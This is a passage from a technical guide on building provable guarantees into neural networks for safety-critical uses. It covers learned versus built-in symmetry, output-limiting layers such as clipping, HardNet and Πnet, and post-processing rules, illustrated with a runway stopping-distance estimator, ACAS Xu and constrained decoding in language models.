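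Chaman and Dokmanić's experiments show how such training can fail. A network trained on shifted images gave consistent answers for 97.8% of ordinary test images, but only 84.9% when the images were turned upside down. The network with adaptive sampling stayed at 100%. Both networks were less than 50% accurate on the upside-down images, so guaranteed consistency did not ensure accuracy. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports a similar gap on test data and unfamiliar data for every class of network it examined.

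According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error that remains with random copies shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of copies, so halving the error takes four times as many.

The clearest recent measurements come from chemistry, where networks called interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) tested 64 trained models by rotating small clusters of atoms and measuring how far the energy and forces departed from exact symmetry. A perfect model scores 1, and one with a departure of 0.001 on the paper's scale scores 0.37.

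Models with built-in rotational symmetry mostly scored 1.000, while several families that had to learn it scored close to zero. The scale is so strict that a departure of only 0.007 from exact symmetry would score below 0.001. A model that scores near zero is therefore not exactly symmetric, but it may still be useful.

The study also shows that a guarantee covers only the transformations that the designers built in. One model, DPA-4-Pro, scored 0.99 for rotations but 0.04 on a test of mirror symmetry, which its structure does not enforce. Hänseroth and Dreßler note that averaging the predictions for the atoms and their mirror image restores exact mirror symmetry but doubles the computation.

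### Whether built-in symmetry still improves accuracy

Developers of large scientific models have increasingly dropped built-in symmetry because augmentation often gives similar accuracy with simpler code and less computation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) gives AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as the best-known example. Its predecessor had rotational symmetry built in.

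Brehmer and colleagues found in 2024 that, when data were scarce, augmentation could make up for a lack of built-in symmetry given enough passes through the data. But the network with built-in symmetry was more accurate for every amount of computation they tested. They measured computation in theoretical operations, and training times for the same number of operations could differ by up to a factor of ten.

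Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, also measured training time. They trained several kinds of interatomic potential on 34 million molecular structures. The potentials with built-in symmetry improved faster as computation increased, so their advantage grew. Penalising asymmetry during training did not give the same benefit.

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained models without built-in rotational symmetry. On large datasets, these models matched or beat models with the symmetry built in, and they ran faster, but they often needed more passes through the data to train.

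The two groups tested different unconstrained networks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a fairly plain design because ordinary transformers became unstable in their experiments, while Bigi and colleagues used a transformer within each atom's neighbourhood. Results on small datasets are also mixed. In *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025), the network with built-in symmetry improved faster as data increased, but the one trained on augmented data was sometimes more accurate with few examples. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) calls for more systematic comparisons.

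Even Bigi and colleagues build in some symmetries. They estimate that a network could learn to ignore rotations from about 20,000 rotated copies of an atom's surroundings. Learning to ignore the order of 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30! copies, a number with 33 digits. Their network therefore ignores the order by construction, as R3 requires for the speed readings.

Whichever approach proves more accurate, a network that learned its symmetry contains no line of code that a reviewer could link to the requirement. Engineers can add one by averaging the finished network's output over every transformation of the input. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an augmented network averaged in this way exactly matched the one with built-in symmetry in all 245 completed comparisons, but it did not without the averaging. For R3, averaging would take six runs per estimate, whereas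 sorting needs only one. No finite list covers every rotation in space, so averaging over a selection of them generally reduces the error without removing it.

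## Keeping outputs within limits

R1 and R3 restrict how the network handles its inputs. R2 keeps the estimate between 300 and 4,000 m, and engineers can meet it by changing only the last step of the calculation, with a sigmoid or clipping.

### One output: sigmoid or clipping

Let z be the number that the network's last layer produces. A scaled sigmoid turns it into a distance:

estimate = 300 + 3,700 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

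The fraction always lies between 0 and 3,700, so the estimate satisfies R2 for every z. For example, z = 0 gives 2,150 m and z = 2 gives about 3,559 m.

Clipping is the method already used for HLR-14. The network produces a distance directly, and one line of code limits it:

estimate = min(max(z, 300), 4,000)

Neither function ever decreases, so both preserve R1, but they behave differently during training.

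| | Scaled sigmoid | Clipping |
|---|---|---|
| z for an estimate of 1,500 m | About −0.73 | 1,500 |
| Slope at 1,500 m | 811 m per unit of z | 1 |
| Slope at 3,900 m | 97 m per unit of z | 1 |
| Slope beyond the limits | No z is beyond them | 0 |
| Can the estimate be exactly 4,000 m? | Only through rounding | Yes |
| Can engineers add it after training? | No | Yes |

Suppose the true distance for one landing is 3,500 m and the half-trained network's raw output is 5,200 m. Clipping reduces this to 4,000 m, which is still 500 m too long. But a small change in the weights would leave the clipped output at 4,000 m, so the slope is zero and the network learns nothing from that landing. The sigmoid has no completely flat part, although its slope at an output of 3,999 m is only about 1 m per unit of z.

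The simplest remedy is to add clipping only after training. If the true distance is within the limits, this cannot make an estimate worse, because moving an out-of-range estimate to the nearest limit brings it closer to every value within the range. A sigmoid, however, has to be in place during training. Adding one to a network that had already learned to output distances in metres would give almost every landing an estimate of 4,000 m.

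Clipping is the better choice for R2. A reviewer can check it at a glance, and it keeps the raw value available for inspection.

### An estimate within limits can still be dangerous

Clipping a raw estimate of 5,200 m to 4,000 m satisfies R2, but if the raw value was right, the aircraft needs 1,200 m more runway than the software reports. The crew warning compares the estimate with the runway left. With 4,500 m left, clipping prevents a warning that the raw value would have triggered. With 3,500 m left, the warning still sounds, but the predicted overrun is 500 m instead of 1,700 m.

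The lower limit has the opposite effect, because raising an estimate from 150 m to 300 m makes it more cautious. Engineers should therefore check, for each limit, which direction of error is dangerous and whether clipping moves the output in that direction.

The raw value might also be wrong, perhaps because a sensor failed or the landing was unlike any in the dataset. Clipping then hides the fault, because 4,000 m looks like an ordinary estimate. The code should record that it changed the value:

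```
raw      = network(inputs)
estimate = min(max(raw, 300), 4000)     # [R2] stay within 300..4,000 m
limited  = (raw < 300) or (raw > 4000)  # report every use of the limit
```

Invalid numbers need a separate check. The software can use the out-of-range flag to warn the crew whatever the estimate is, and engineers can count how often the flag appears. A sigmoid makes this harder because it produces no out-of-range value, such as 5,200, to log, so the only sign of trouble is an estimate unusually close to 4,000.

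### Limits that link several outputs

Some requirements concern several outputs at once. Suppose a second network sets the pressures y₁ and y₂ in the left and right brakes, and the pump can supply at most 4 units in total. Clipping each pressure to at most 2 would keep the total within the pump's limit, but it would also rule out safe combinations such as (3, 1).

A projection layer instead moves the raw output to the nearest permitted point. To derive the formula, write the limit as a·y ≤ b, where a·y means a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … and so on for every output. If the raw output y already satisfies the limit, it stays where it is. Otherwise the nearest permitted point z lies on the boundary, where a·z = b. The shortest route to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is the direction of a, so

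z = y − ta

for some number t. Substituting this into a·z = b gives a·y − t|a|² = b, where |a|² is the sum of the squares of a's entries. Therefore t = (a·y − b)/|a|². ReLU covers the case where no correction is necessary:

z = y − a × ReLU(a·y − b) / |a|²

For the brakes, a = (1, 1), b = 4 and |a|² = 2. A raw output of (3, 2) has a total of 5, which is 1 too high, so the layer subtracts 1/2 from each pressure and returns (2.5, 1.5). The points (2, 2) and (3, 1) also meet the limit, but they are further from (3, 2).

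The nearest point is not always the safest. This correction keeps the difference between the pressures at 1, which suits brakes because the difference turns the aircraft. It would be less suitable if the ratio mattered instead, because it raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.67. The result also depends on the units, since the formula treats one unit of each output as equally important.

If the pressures have to total exactly 4, the same formula works without the ReLU. It then also raises totals that are too low, so (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 2.5). For several equations at once, written By = c with one row of B for each equation, Iftakher, Golder and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints*, derive the projection in the same way. The correction has to be a combination of the rows of B, so z = y − Bᵀλ, where Bᵀ is B with its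 rows and columns exchanged. Substituting this into Bz = c gives λ, and hence

z = y − Bᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹(By − c)

The inverse exists only if no equation follows from the others. Iftakher and colleagues tested this layer on a simulated distillation column with nine outputs and four such equations, including one that requires the flows in and out to balance. The average violation was about 9 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the level of rounding error, and the mean squared error was 23% lower than without the layer.

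### HardNet: several limits in one step

With several inequalities, correcting one can break another. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a formula that corrects them all at once. Each row of a matrix A defines a quantity that must stay between a lower and an upper limit, and the limits and A itself may depend on the network's inputs. The layer takes three lines:

```
q      = A @ y                                # the limited quantities
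excess = relu(q - upper) - relu(lower - q)    # how far each is out of range
z      = y - A_pinv @ excess                  # correct all of them together
```

The matrix `A_pinv` is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. It converts a desired change in the limited quantities into the smallest change in the outputs that produces it. Multiplying A by `A_pinv` gives the identity matrix, so the correction subtracts each limited quantity's excess from it, which clips those quantities rather than the outputs themselves.

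Suppose the left brake also has its own maximum of 3. For the raw output (3, 2), the limited quantities are the left pressure, 3, which is within its limit, and the total, 5, which is too high by 1. The layer has to lower the total by 1 while keeping the left pressure at exactly 3, so it returns (3, 1).

The point (2.5, 1.5) would also satisfy both limits and is closer to the raw output, so HardNet's layer is not a projection in the strict sense. Min and Azizan describe the layer as moving the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits the output already satisfies. This would surprise an engineer who expects the nearest point, so the design description should specify which rule the layer follows.

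The formula requires the rows of A to be independent, so there cannot be more limited quantities than outputs. Adding a maximum for the right brake would make three limited quantities for two outputs, and the formula would no longer work. The limits must also leave at least one permitted point. When the rows are independent, this is true whenever no lower limit exceeds its upper limit, which code can check in one line.

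The independence condition can be hard to confirm if A varies. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) describes using the layer to make a learned model of a physical system stable. A second function assigns a score to each state, and the constraint requires that score to keep falling. The coefficients in a are then the slopes of the score, and the formula divides by |a|². The correction fails if all the slopes are zero anywhere other than at the resting state, so engineers still have to verify that this never happens.

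Min and Azizan also proved that the layer preserves universal approximation. If the target function satisfies the limits, the layer can multiply the network's error by at most a fixed factor, which depends on A. Making the raw error small enough therefore makes the final error as small as desired. For projection to the nearest point of a convex set, the factor is 1, so the correction never increases the straight-line error. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.)

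In one experiment, networks learned a curve from 50 points in the middle of its range, with known limits on the curve's values over the whole range. HardNet, which enforces such limits, had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network, because the limits supplied information where there were no data.

A harder test had 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, and the networks had to minimise an objective function. HardNet's objective value was within about 1.3% of a conventional solver's, with no constraint violations at the reported precision. It took 6.7 milliseconds to process the test set, compared with 1,182 for the solver and 0.3 for an ordinary network. The ordinary network achieved a much lower objective value only by violating every equation.

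The limits can also worsen performance slightly. When Min and Azizan trained a controller to steer around two obstacles, it scored 519, where lower is better. A network trained with a penalty instead scored 480 but broke the safety limits.

### Πnet: repeated correction

Many problems have more limits than outputs, or limits with curved boundaries. In general, these problems have no single formula for the nearest permitted point, so the layer has to approach it in steps. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) does this for any convex set of permitted outputs that splits into two simpler sets.

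For the pump limit, the method adds a third number, w, to the two pressures. One set contains all the points where w equals the total pressure, and the other contains all the points where w is at most 4. Projecting onto either set is easy. Starting from the raw output, each iteration has three steps:

1. Project the current point onto the first set, so that w equals the total.
2. Continue the same distance beyond that result, average the pressures with the raw output, and clip w to 4.
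3. Shift the current point by the difference between the results of steps 2 and 1.

The output is the result of step 1 in the last iteration. With convenient settings and a raw output of (3, 2), the total pressure is 5 in the first iteration, then 4.333, 4.111 and 4.037. The excess over 4 shrinks to a third each time and first falls below 0.001 in the eighth iteration. The pressures approach (2.5, 1.5), but the total is still slightly above 4 no matter when the code stops.

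The output satisfies any required equations, apart from rounding, after any number of iterations, because the last operation is always a projection onto the first set. How closely it satisfies the inequalities does depend on the number of iterations. The convergence proof also requires that some point satisfy the constraints with some margin.

Grontas and colleagues counted a solution as good if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective value was within 5% of the best. On problems like HardNet's hardest test, Πnet met both conditions in the vast majority of cases. For a single problem with 100 outputs, Πnet took 5.6 milliseconds and a conventional solver took about 33. With 1,000 outputs, Πnet took 6.3 milliseconds and the solver took about 10 seconds.

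The number of iterations needed depends on how engineers write the constraints. On the larger problem, 50 iterations were enough after the code rescaled the equations and tuned the settings. Without the rescaling, the tuning procedure set the number to 350.

Grontas and colleagues also compared training a network with the layer to adding the layer after training. The final violations were the same, but the objective value was about 2.2% above the best when they added the layer afterwards and 0.2% above it when they trained with the layer for a similar time. More training improved only the network trained with the layer.

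The advice to add clipping after training still holds for the stopping-distance network, but these networks learned by minimising an objective function, without correct answers to copy. Suppose the function is lowest at y = x + 2, but only values up to x are permitted, and the best of those is x − 2. A network trained without the limit learns x + 2, which the layer then moves to x, the nearest permitted value, even though x − 2 is better. The stopping-distance network avoids this problem because it learns from correct answers that already satisfy R2.

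### HardNet++ and KKT-Hardnet: curved constraints

Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, extend HardNet to constraints with curved boundaries, including sets that are not convex. At each iteration, the layer replaces every constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current output, takes a HardNet-like step towards satisfying it, and starts again from the new point. For one constraint with slopes s and a violation of r, the step is

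new y = y − s × r / (|s|² + ε)

where ε is a small positive number. Take the raw output (3, 2) again, but with the requirement y₁² + y₂² ≤ 4. The left side is 13, so the violation is 9. With ε = 0.3, the violation falls to 1.59 after one step, 0.13 after two and 0.003 after three.

The number ε damps the steps. Without it, the layer would compute each step to keep every satisfied constraint at exactly its current value, as HardNet did with the left brake. When boundaries curve, this can stop the output from ever reaching the permitted region. Damping lets those values change somewhat. It also ensures that the matrix the layer inverts always has an inverse, so the layer can handle more constraints than outputs.

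Goertzen and colleagues proved that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step if a permitted point exists, the damping is strong enough, the constraints do not change too abruptly, and the slope of the total violation is never zero while any violation remains. The last condition can easily fail. Suppose the output is a position that must stay outside a circular obstacle. At the exact centre of the circle, the constraint's slope is zero in every direction, so the step is zero and the layer leaves the position unchanged.

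In a test, the method planned a small robot's route around an obstacle, with 50 outputs and 80 constraints. After 500 iterations, the worst violation of the robot's equations of motion across 100 cases was 0.058, and the average was 0.0013. The objective value, where lower is better, averaged 1.4% above a conventional solver's and was 18% above it in the worst case.

KKT-Hardnet, the method of Iftakher and colleagues, handles similar constraints by solving the equations that a nearest permitted point must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. For each inequality, the layer adds two unknowns: the remaining room s before the output reaches the limit, and the strength μ with which the limit pushes the output back. Neither may be negative, and a limit can push only when there is no room left. One equation expresses all of this:

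μ + s − √(μ² + s²) = 0

The layer then solves the whole system with Newton's method, which also replaces curves with straight-line approximations at each step. In most tests, it stopped at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ or after 30 steps. If the permitted set is not convex, the result may satisfy the constraints without being the nearest point that does.

The average violations were very small, from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, but the predictions were sometimes much less accurate. With all six equations for the distillation column, including two curved ones, the mean squared error was 0.11, compared with 4 × 10⁻⁸ for an ordinary network. Iftakher and colleagues explain that an ordinary network fits the data even where the data do not satisfy the known physics.

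A small example with a deliberately false requirement is even clearer. KKT-Hardnet had to learn y = x² for x between 1 and 2 while keeping y ≤ x, which is false everywhere in that range except at x = 1. It satisfied the requirement to within 10⁻⁹, but its error was about 36 times that of the ordinary network.

### Soft-radial projection: staying inside the boundary

Projection causes the same problem in training as clipping. The raw outputs (3, 2) and (4, 3) both become (2.5, 1.5) under the pump limit, so they produce the same training loss. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this by keeping every output strictly inside the permitted region, much as a sigmoid does.

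Engineers choose a fixed point, called the anchor, well inside the permitted region. The layer draws a line from the anchor towards the raw output, ending at the region's boundary, or at the raw output if that is already permitted. It then returns the point a fraction r of the way along this line. As the raw output moves further from the anchor, r rises towards 1 but never reaches it.

With an anchor at (1, 1), the line towards (3, 2) meets the pump limit at about (2.33, 1.67). If r is 0.85, the layer returns about (2.13, 1.57), with a total of 3.7. Different raw outputs always give different results. But the slope still becomes very small far beyond the boundary, and the layer can approach the limit but never reach it, even when the best answer lies exactly on it.

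The layer also moves outputs that were already permitted. With r = 0.55, for example, (2, 1) becomes (1.55, 1). Schneider and Kuhn therefore intend it to be included from the start of training, not added later to correct a finished network.

A test of soft-radial projection involved dividing money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each. Soft-radial projection had a Sharpe ratio, which compares an investment's return with its variability, of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for projection to the nearest point and 0.46 for HardNet. The limits on each asset and the fixed total make 12 constraints on 11 outputs, one more than HardNet's formula accepts. The test therefore used an adapted version of HardNet with a further correction, so the result is not a fair test of the original.

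On a second task, sending taxis to different parts of a city, soft-radial projection and HardNet both served 84% of demand, while projection to the nearest point served 72%. Soft-radial projection took less than a millisecond in both tests, and the other two took between 6 and 14 milliseconds.

Πnet also projects to the nearest point and trained well on its own benchmarks, so the results above do not show that projection generally trains badly. Engineers who need such a layer should compare both methods on their own data.

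### What the requirement must state

The timings in this table come from different problems and computers, so they are only a rough guide.

| Layer | Constraints | What must be true | Violation left in tests | Accuracy in tests | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear limits and equations, no more than the number of outputs | Independent rows; a permitted point exists | None at the precision reported | Cost about 1.3% above a solver's | 6.7 ms for a test set |
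| Πnet | Convex sets | A point satisfies the constraints with room to spare | Usually below 0.001 | Cost 0.2% above the best | 5.6 ms for one problem, 13 ms for 1,024 |
| HardNet++ | Curved limits and equations | A permitted point exists; slopes do not vanish too early | Up to 0.058 after 500 iterations | Cost 1.4% above a solver's on average | Not reported |
| KKT-Hardnet | Curved limits and equations | Independent constraints; Newton's method converges | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ on average | From 39% lower error than an ordinary network to far higher | Not reported |
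| Soft-radial projection | Convex sets | A known point strictly inside | None | Best or joint best in two tasks | Under 1 ms |

Clipping satisfies its constraints exactly, because it returns either the raw value or a stored limit. HardNet and soft-radial projection also satisfy theirs exactly, apart from rounding. For all three methods, the requirement can consist of the limit alone, and a reviewer can trace it to a few lines of code.

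The other three layers satisfy the inequalities only to within a tolerance, and only after enough iterations. Good results on test cases do not prove that the same number of iterations is enough for every input and every set of weights. An average violation is not enough either, because the requirement covers the worst case. So the requirement has to state the tolerance, the maximum number of iterations and what happens if the layer fails. For the brakes, it might read:

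> The two brake pressures shall total at most 4 units. The limiting layer shall use a limit of 3.999 for the total and run for 50 iterations. If the total still exceeds 4 after the last iteration, or if no permitted pressures exist, the software shall reject both pressures and report a fault.

Aiming slightly below the real limit leaves room for the remaining error. The comparison at the end guarantees by construction that the software never passes on a total above 4, even if the layer fails to converge. The engineers still have to show that the software rarely rejects the pressures. Because the number of iterations is fixed, they can also calculate the longest time the layer can take.

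Tolerances need physical units because scaling can make a significant error look negligible. If engineers have scaled the stopping distance so that R2's range runs from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 0.001 represents 3.7 m.

The case where no permitted point exists also affects the exact methods. If R4's floor is 5,000 m, above R2's maximum, HardNet's formula would leave a raw estimate of 4,500 m unchanged, because the two corrections of 500 m cancel out, and the result would violate both requirements without any error message. Clipping always returns a value that satisfies one of them, but the order of the operations determines which:

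min(max(4,500, 5,000), 4,000) = 4,000

max(min(4,500, 4,000), 5,000) = 5,000

The requirement therefore has to state which limit takes priority.

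## Adding fixed rules after the network

R4's floor, v²/(2μg), varies with speed and friction, but fixed code after the network can enforce it just as clipping enforces R2. Such code is called post-processing. It is the easiest part of the system to trace because people write it like any other safety-critical software, starting from low-level requirements:

> LLR-4.1: Compute the floor in metres as v²/(2 × μ × 9.81), where v is the median speed reading in m/s.
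>
> LLR-4.2: Return the larger of the floor and the network's estimate.

The code has one line for each:

```
floor    = v * v / (2 * mu * 9.81)    # [LLR-4.1]
estimate = max(raw, floor)            # [LLR-4.2]
```

For a touchdown at 70 m/s with μ at 0.3, the floor is 4,900/5.886, or about 832 m. The rule therefore raises a raw estimate of 700 m to 832 m and leaves one of 900 m unchanged. Both cases are useful tests, and testers can run them without the network by supplying the raw values themselves. A test suite that never triggers the floor is clearly incomplete.

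The larger of two numbers is never less than either of them, so the result satisfies R4 for every value of the weights. But this proof assumes that the inputs are correct. If the software receives a friction coefficient of 0.3 when the true value is 0.15, it will apply a floor of 832 m instead of 1,665 m. A coefficient of zero would make the code divide by zero, so the permitted inputs must exclude it. Later lines of code, such as the clipping for R2, must not lower the result.

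Fixed rules like this follow three patterns:

| Pattern | What the fixed code does | When the final output provably meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Changes the network's output | The code turns every possible raw output into a permitted one |
| Fallback | Runs a check, and takes the answer from another source if the check fails | Every answer that passes the check meets the requirement, and so does every answer from the other source |
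| Restriction | Removes forbidden choices before the software picks one | At least one choice always remains, the process finishes, and every output it can produce meets the requirement |

R4's floor is a correction, as is clipping.

### Correction: enlarging the boxes around detected objects

In a self-driving car, a detector draws a box around each object in the camera image, and the software that plans the car's path treats the space outside the boxes as empty. A box that covers only half of another car could therefore cause a collision. *Unaligned but Safe* (Schuster, Seferis and colleagues, 2022) adds code that enlarges every box around its centre before the planner receives it.

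They calculate how much enlargement is enough from a common measure of accuracy, intersection over union. This is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. If it is at least α, multiplying the predicted box's width and height by

k = (2 − α)/α

always covers the true box.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box has the same height but covers only the left half, so α is 0.5. The predicted box extends 25 pixels to either side of its centre. The far edge of the true box is 75 pixels from that centre, so the predicted box must become three times as wide to reach it.

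No other arrangement of the boxes requires more enlargement. Their overlap has at least α times the area of the true box, so its width and height are also at least α times the true box's. Enlarging the overlap by a factor of k therefore covers the true box. The enlarged predicted box covers it too, because the predicted box contains the overlap and still does after both grow by the same factor.

Schuster and colleagues compared this proven worst case with measurements from a small detector, YOLOv5s, on 1,028 simulated driving images. For cars in the training images with α at 0.5, the boxes had to be widened by a factor of 1.075 on average and 2.26 at most, while the proven factor was 3. The largest measured factor was about ten standard deviations above the average. A margin of six standard deviations would have given a factor of 1.78, which was too small.

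An earlier version, in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021), uses the largest factor found in the training data. This gives smaller boxes, but they are large enough only if the errors on later images are no worse than those in the training data.

If the planner keeps its own safety margin of 50 cm on each side, the factor falls only from 3 to 2.87, because a large car seen diagonally can be 7.43 m wide. A more accurate detector lowers the factor much more, to 1.22 when α is 0.9.

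The proof assumes that the detector found the object and that its box overlaps the true one by at least α. Software on the road cannot check either assumption because it does not have the true box. The code guarantees by construction that every box grows by a factor of k, but engineers need test statistics to argue that the enlarged box covers the car. If the detector misses the car, there is no box to enlarge, a problem Schuster and colleagues leave to future work. Tripling the width and height also makes the box's area nine times as large, so the planner may brake for cars that are not in its way.

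### Fallback: keeping part of the tables in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It looks up the best one in tables that take up about 4 GB, more memory than most avionics computers have. Neural networks can approximate the tables in much less space, but they sometimes give a different advisory than the tables would. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined how encounters develop over time when an early prototype's networks choose the advisories, and found that the networks were not safe.

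In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues used networks for most situations and kept the original tables for the rest. They divided the possible positions and headings of the other aircraft into 304,000 boxes, with edges at the tables' grid values. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could output only advisories the tables also give there. A fast, approximate verifier dealt with the easier boxes in about 15 minutes. Two slower verifiers then worked on the remaining boxes for 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

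For each box that has no proof, the installed software stores the table entries. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current situation. If the software has table entries for that box, it takes the advisory from them. Otherwise, it runs the network. The final advisory is therefore always one that the tables give somewhere in that box.

This argument has several assumptions:

- **The tables are right.** They belong to an approved standard, so this is reasonable, but the proof shows only that the new system agrees with them.
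- **Any advisory from the same box is acceptable.** The tables give a single advisory in 87% of boxes. In the others, the network may output any of the advisories found there, even if the tables would give a different one at that exact point.
- **Other speeds are no worse.** The proof covers aircraft flying at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. Damour and colleagues say that this is the worst case most of the time, which leaves some cases unproved.

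The list of stored boxes applies to only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the proofs after retraining, as with any post-training verification. Checking the output instead would avoid this. For instance, the stopping-distance software could use a conservative braking table whenever the raw estimate is below R4's floor or is not a valid number. If every value in the table is at least the floor, the final estimate would never be below it, whatever the weights.

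Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replace the proofs with exhaustive testing. They worked with two simplified, open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical avoidance. After training, they ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
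| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system is correct at every grid point, but situations in flight usually fall between these points. The software therefore rounds each situation to the nearest point before choosing an advisory. The original system interpolates between points in its tables instead, so the two systems can still disagree.

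### Restriction: masking the words a language model may use

A correction or a fallback acts on a finished output. If the software chooses from a list of options, engineers can have the forbidden ones removed before it chooses. The two simplified collision-avoidance systems also do this. Their networks score each advisory, and the software picks the highest-scoring one that is allowed to follow the previous advisory. For example, it cannot tell a pilot to climb right after ordering a strong descent.

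The most common use of this pattern is in language models, where it is called grammar-constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Other programs often need the text in a strict format such as JSON, so fixed code sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then scales up the rest to add up to 1.

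Suppose a model reads a runway report and has to fill in the friction coefficient, which the format defines as a number:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown" | 0.6 | 0 |
| "0" | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| "1" | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The format requires a number, so the output will be a normal-looking friction value even though the most likely answer was that the report gave none. The designer should have included "unknown" among the permitted answers.

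Masking guarantees the format only if the model finishes its output. Developers usually limit the number of tokens, and Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, point out that ordinary masking takes no account of this limit. The software can stop halfway through a JSON object, leaving text that no program can read. Their method permits a token only if

tokens so far + this token + fewest tokens needed to finish ≤ limit

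For instance, if four tokens remain and closing all the open brackets takes two, the code will not allow a new section that needs five. In tests, the method produced valid JSON under strict limits where existing methods mostly failed. An output that fits the limit can still have poor content, so the paper combines the method with search techniques that compare several possible continuations.

Evidence is mixed on how masking affects the content of outputs. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested small language models on tasks with known answers. Masking raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the correct answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

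In another of Ray's tests, a model had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output had the correct format with or without masking, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when masking was on. Nearly all the errors were in the meeting's length. One request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would have accepted.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that most of the loss in accuracy comes from asking for a format at all. Across six models with public weights, the request lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Most of the newer closed models they tested lost almost no accuracy from the request, but masking could still reduce it in particular formats. GPT-5.4 nano gained about 2 points on maths problems when the software enforced JSON,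 but lost 59 when it enforced XML, another common format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that masking itself is harmless in a fair comparison. Their proof uses the same arithmetic as the friction example. If the correct answer is permitted, masking divides its probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot fall. In experiments that kept the prompt and required format the same, masking maintained or improved accuracy. Rules that excluded impossible answers, such as ones with the wrong number of letters, helped most, raising accuracy by up to 17.4%.

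The proof also assumes that the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same. A format that leaves no room for reasoning breaks this assumption, which may explain part of the loss in Ray's main test. The calendar result is harder to reconcile with the proof, because both versions had to produce the same kind of entry.

Masking can make large models less accurate too. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports that one model with 405 billion weights was right on the first attempt 92.5% of the time without masking and 35.0% with it, though it recovered after further attempts. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that training models to work under a grammar improved their masked results by an average of 9.8 points.

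Ray, like Lee and colleagues, recommends letting the model work through the problem in ordinary text and enforcing the format only on the final answer. Engineers should also test whether the model's answers are correct in the exact format they will use, with masking on, and count correctly formatted wrong answers separately from format errors.

### When the rule does all the work

In all these designs, the safety claim rests on the rule and not on the network, because a guarantee that holds for every value of the weights cannot depend on what the network has learned.

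Christensen and colleagues say that even their worst network would be certifiable, because the stored corrections make up for all its errors. A better network only saves memory, and in the vertical system the corrections take up 99.4% of the total memory.

These two examples do not yet show that the networks save storage compared with a plain table. A table with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, while the finished systems take 4.8 and 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Networks may also be more useful for the real ACAS X tables, which are much larger.

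Engineers can measure a rule's intervention rate, the share of outputs that it changes or replaces. For the two collision-avoidance systems, this is 0.35% and 2.23% of grid points. These low averages could hide frequent interventions in the encounters that matter most, when the aircraft are close together. Damour and colleagues found that their networks agreed with the tables less often as the aircraft got closer. The averages also include long-range points, where there is no danger and the answer is nearly always "clear of conflict".

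R4 has the same problem. Take the force model used earlier to check R1, with a 60-tonne aircraft touching down at 70 m/s, and add 70 m for a one-second delay before the brakes take effect. Suppose the network reproduces the resulting distances perfectly:

| Friction coefficient | Network's estimate | R4's floor | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 664 m | 624 m | 664 m |
| 0.3 | 850 m | 832 m | 850 m |
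| 0.2 | 1,203 m | 1,249 m | 1,249 m (4% higher) |
| 0.1 | 2,145 m | 2,497 m | 2,497 m (16% higher) |

If only 3% of test landings are on runways with a coefficient of 0.2 or less, the overall intervention rate might be about 3%. But on those runways, where an overrun is most likely, the formula replaces the network's answer every time.

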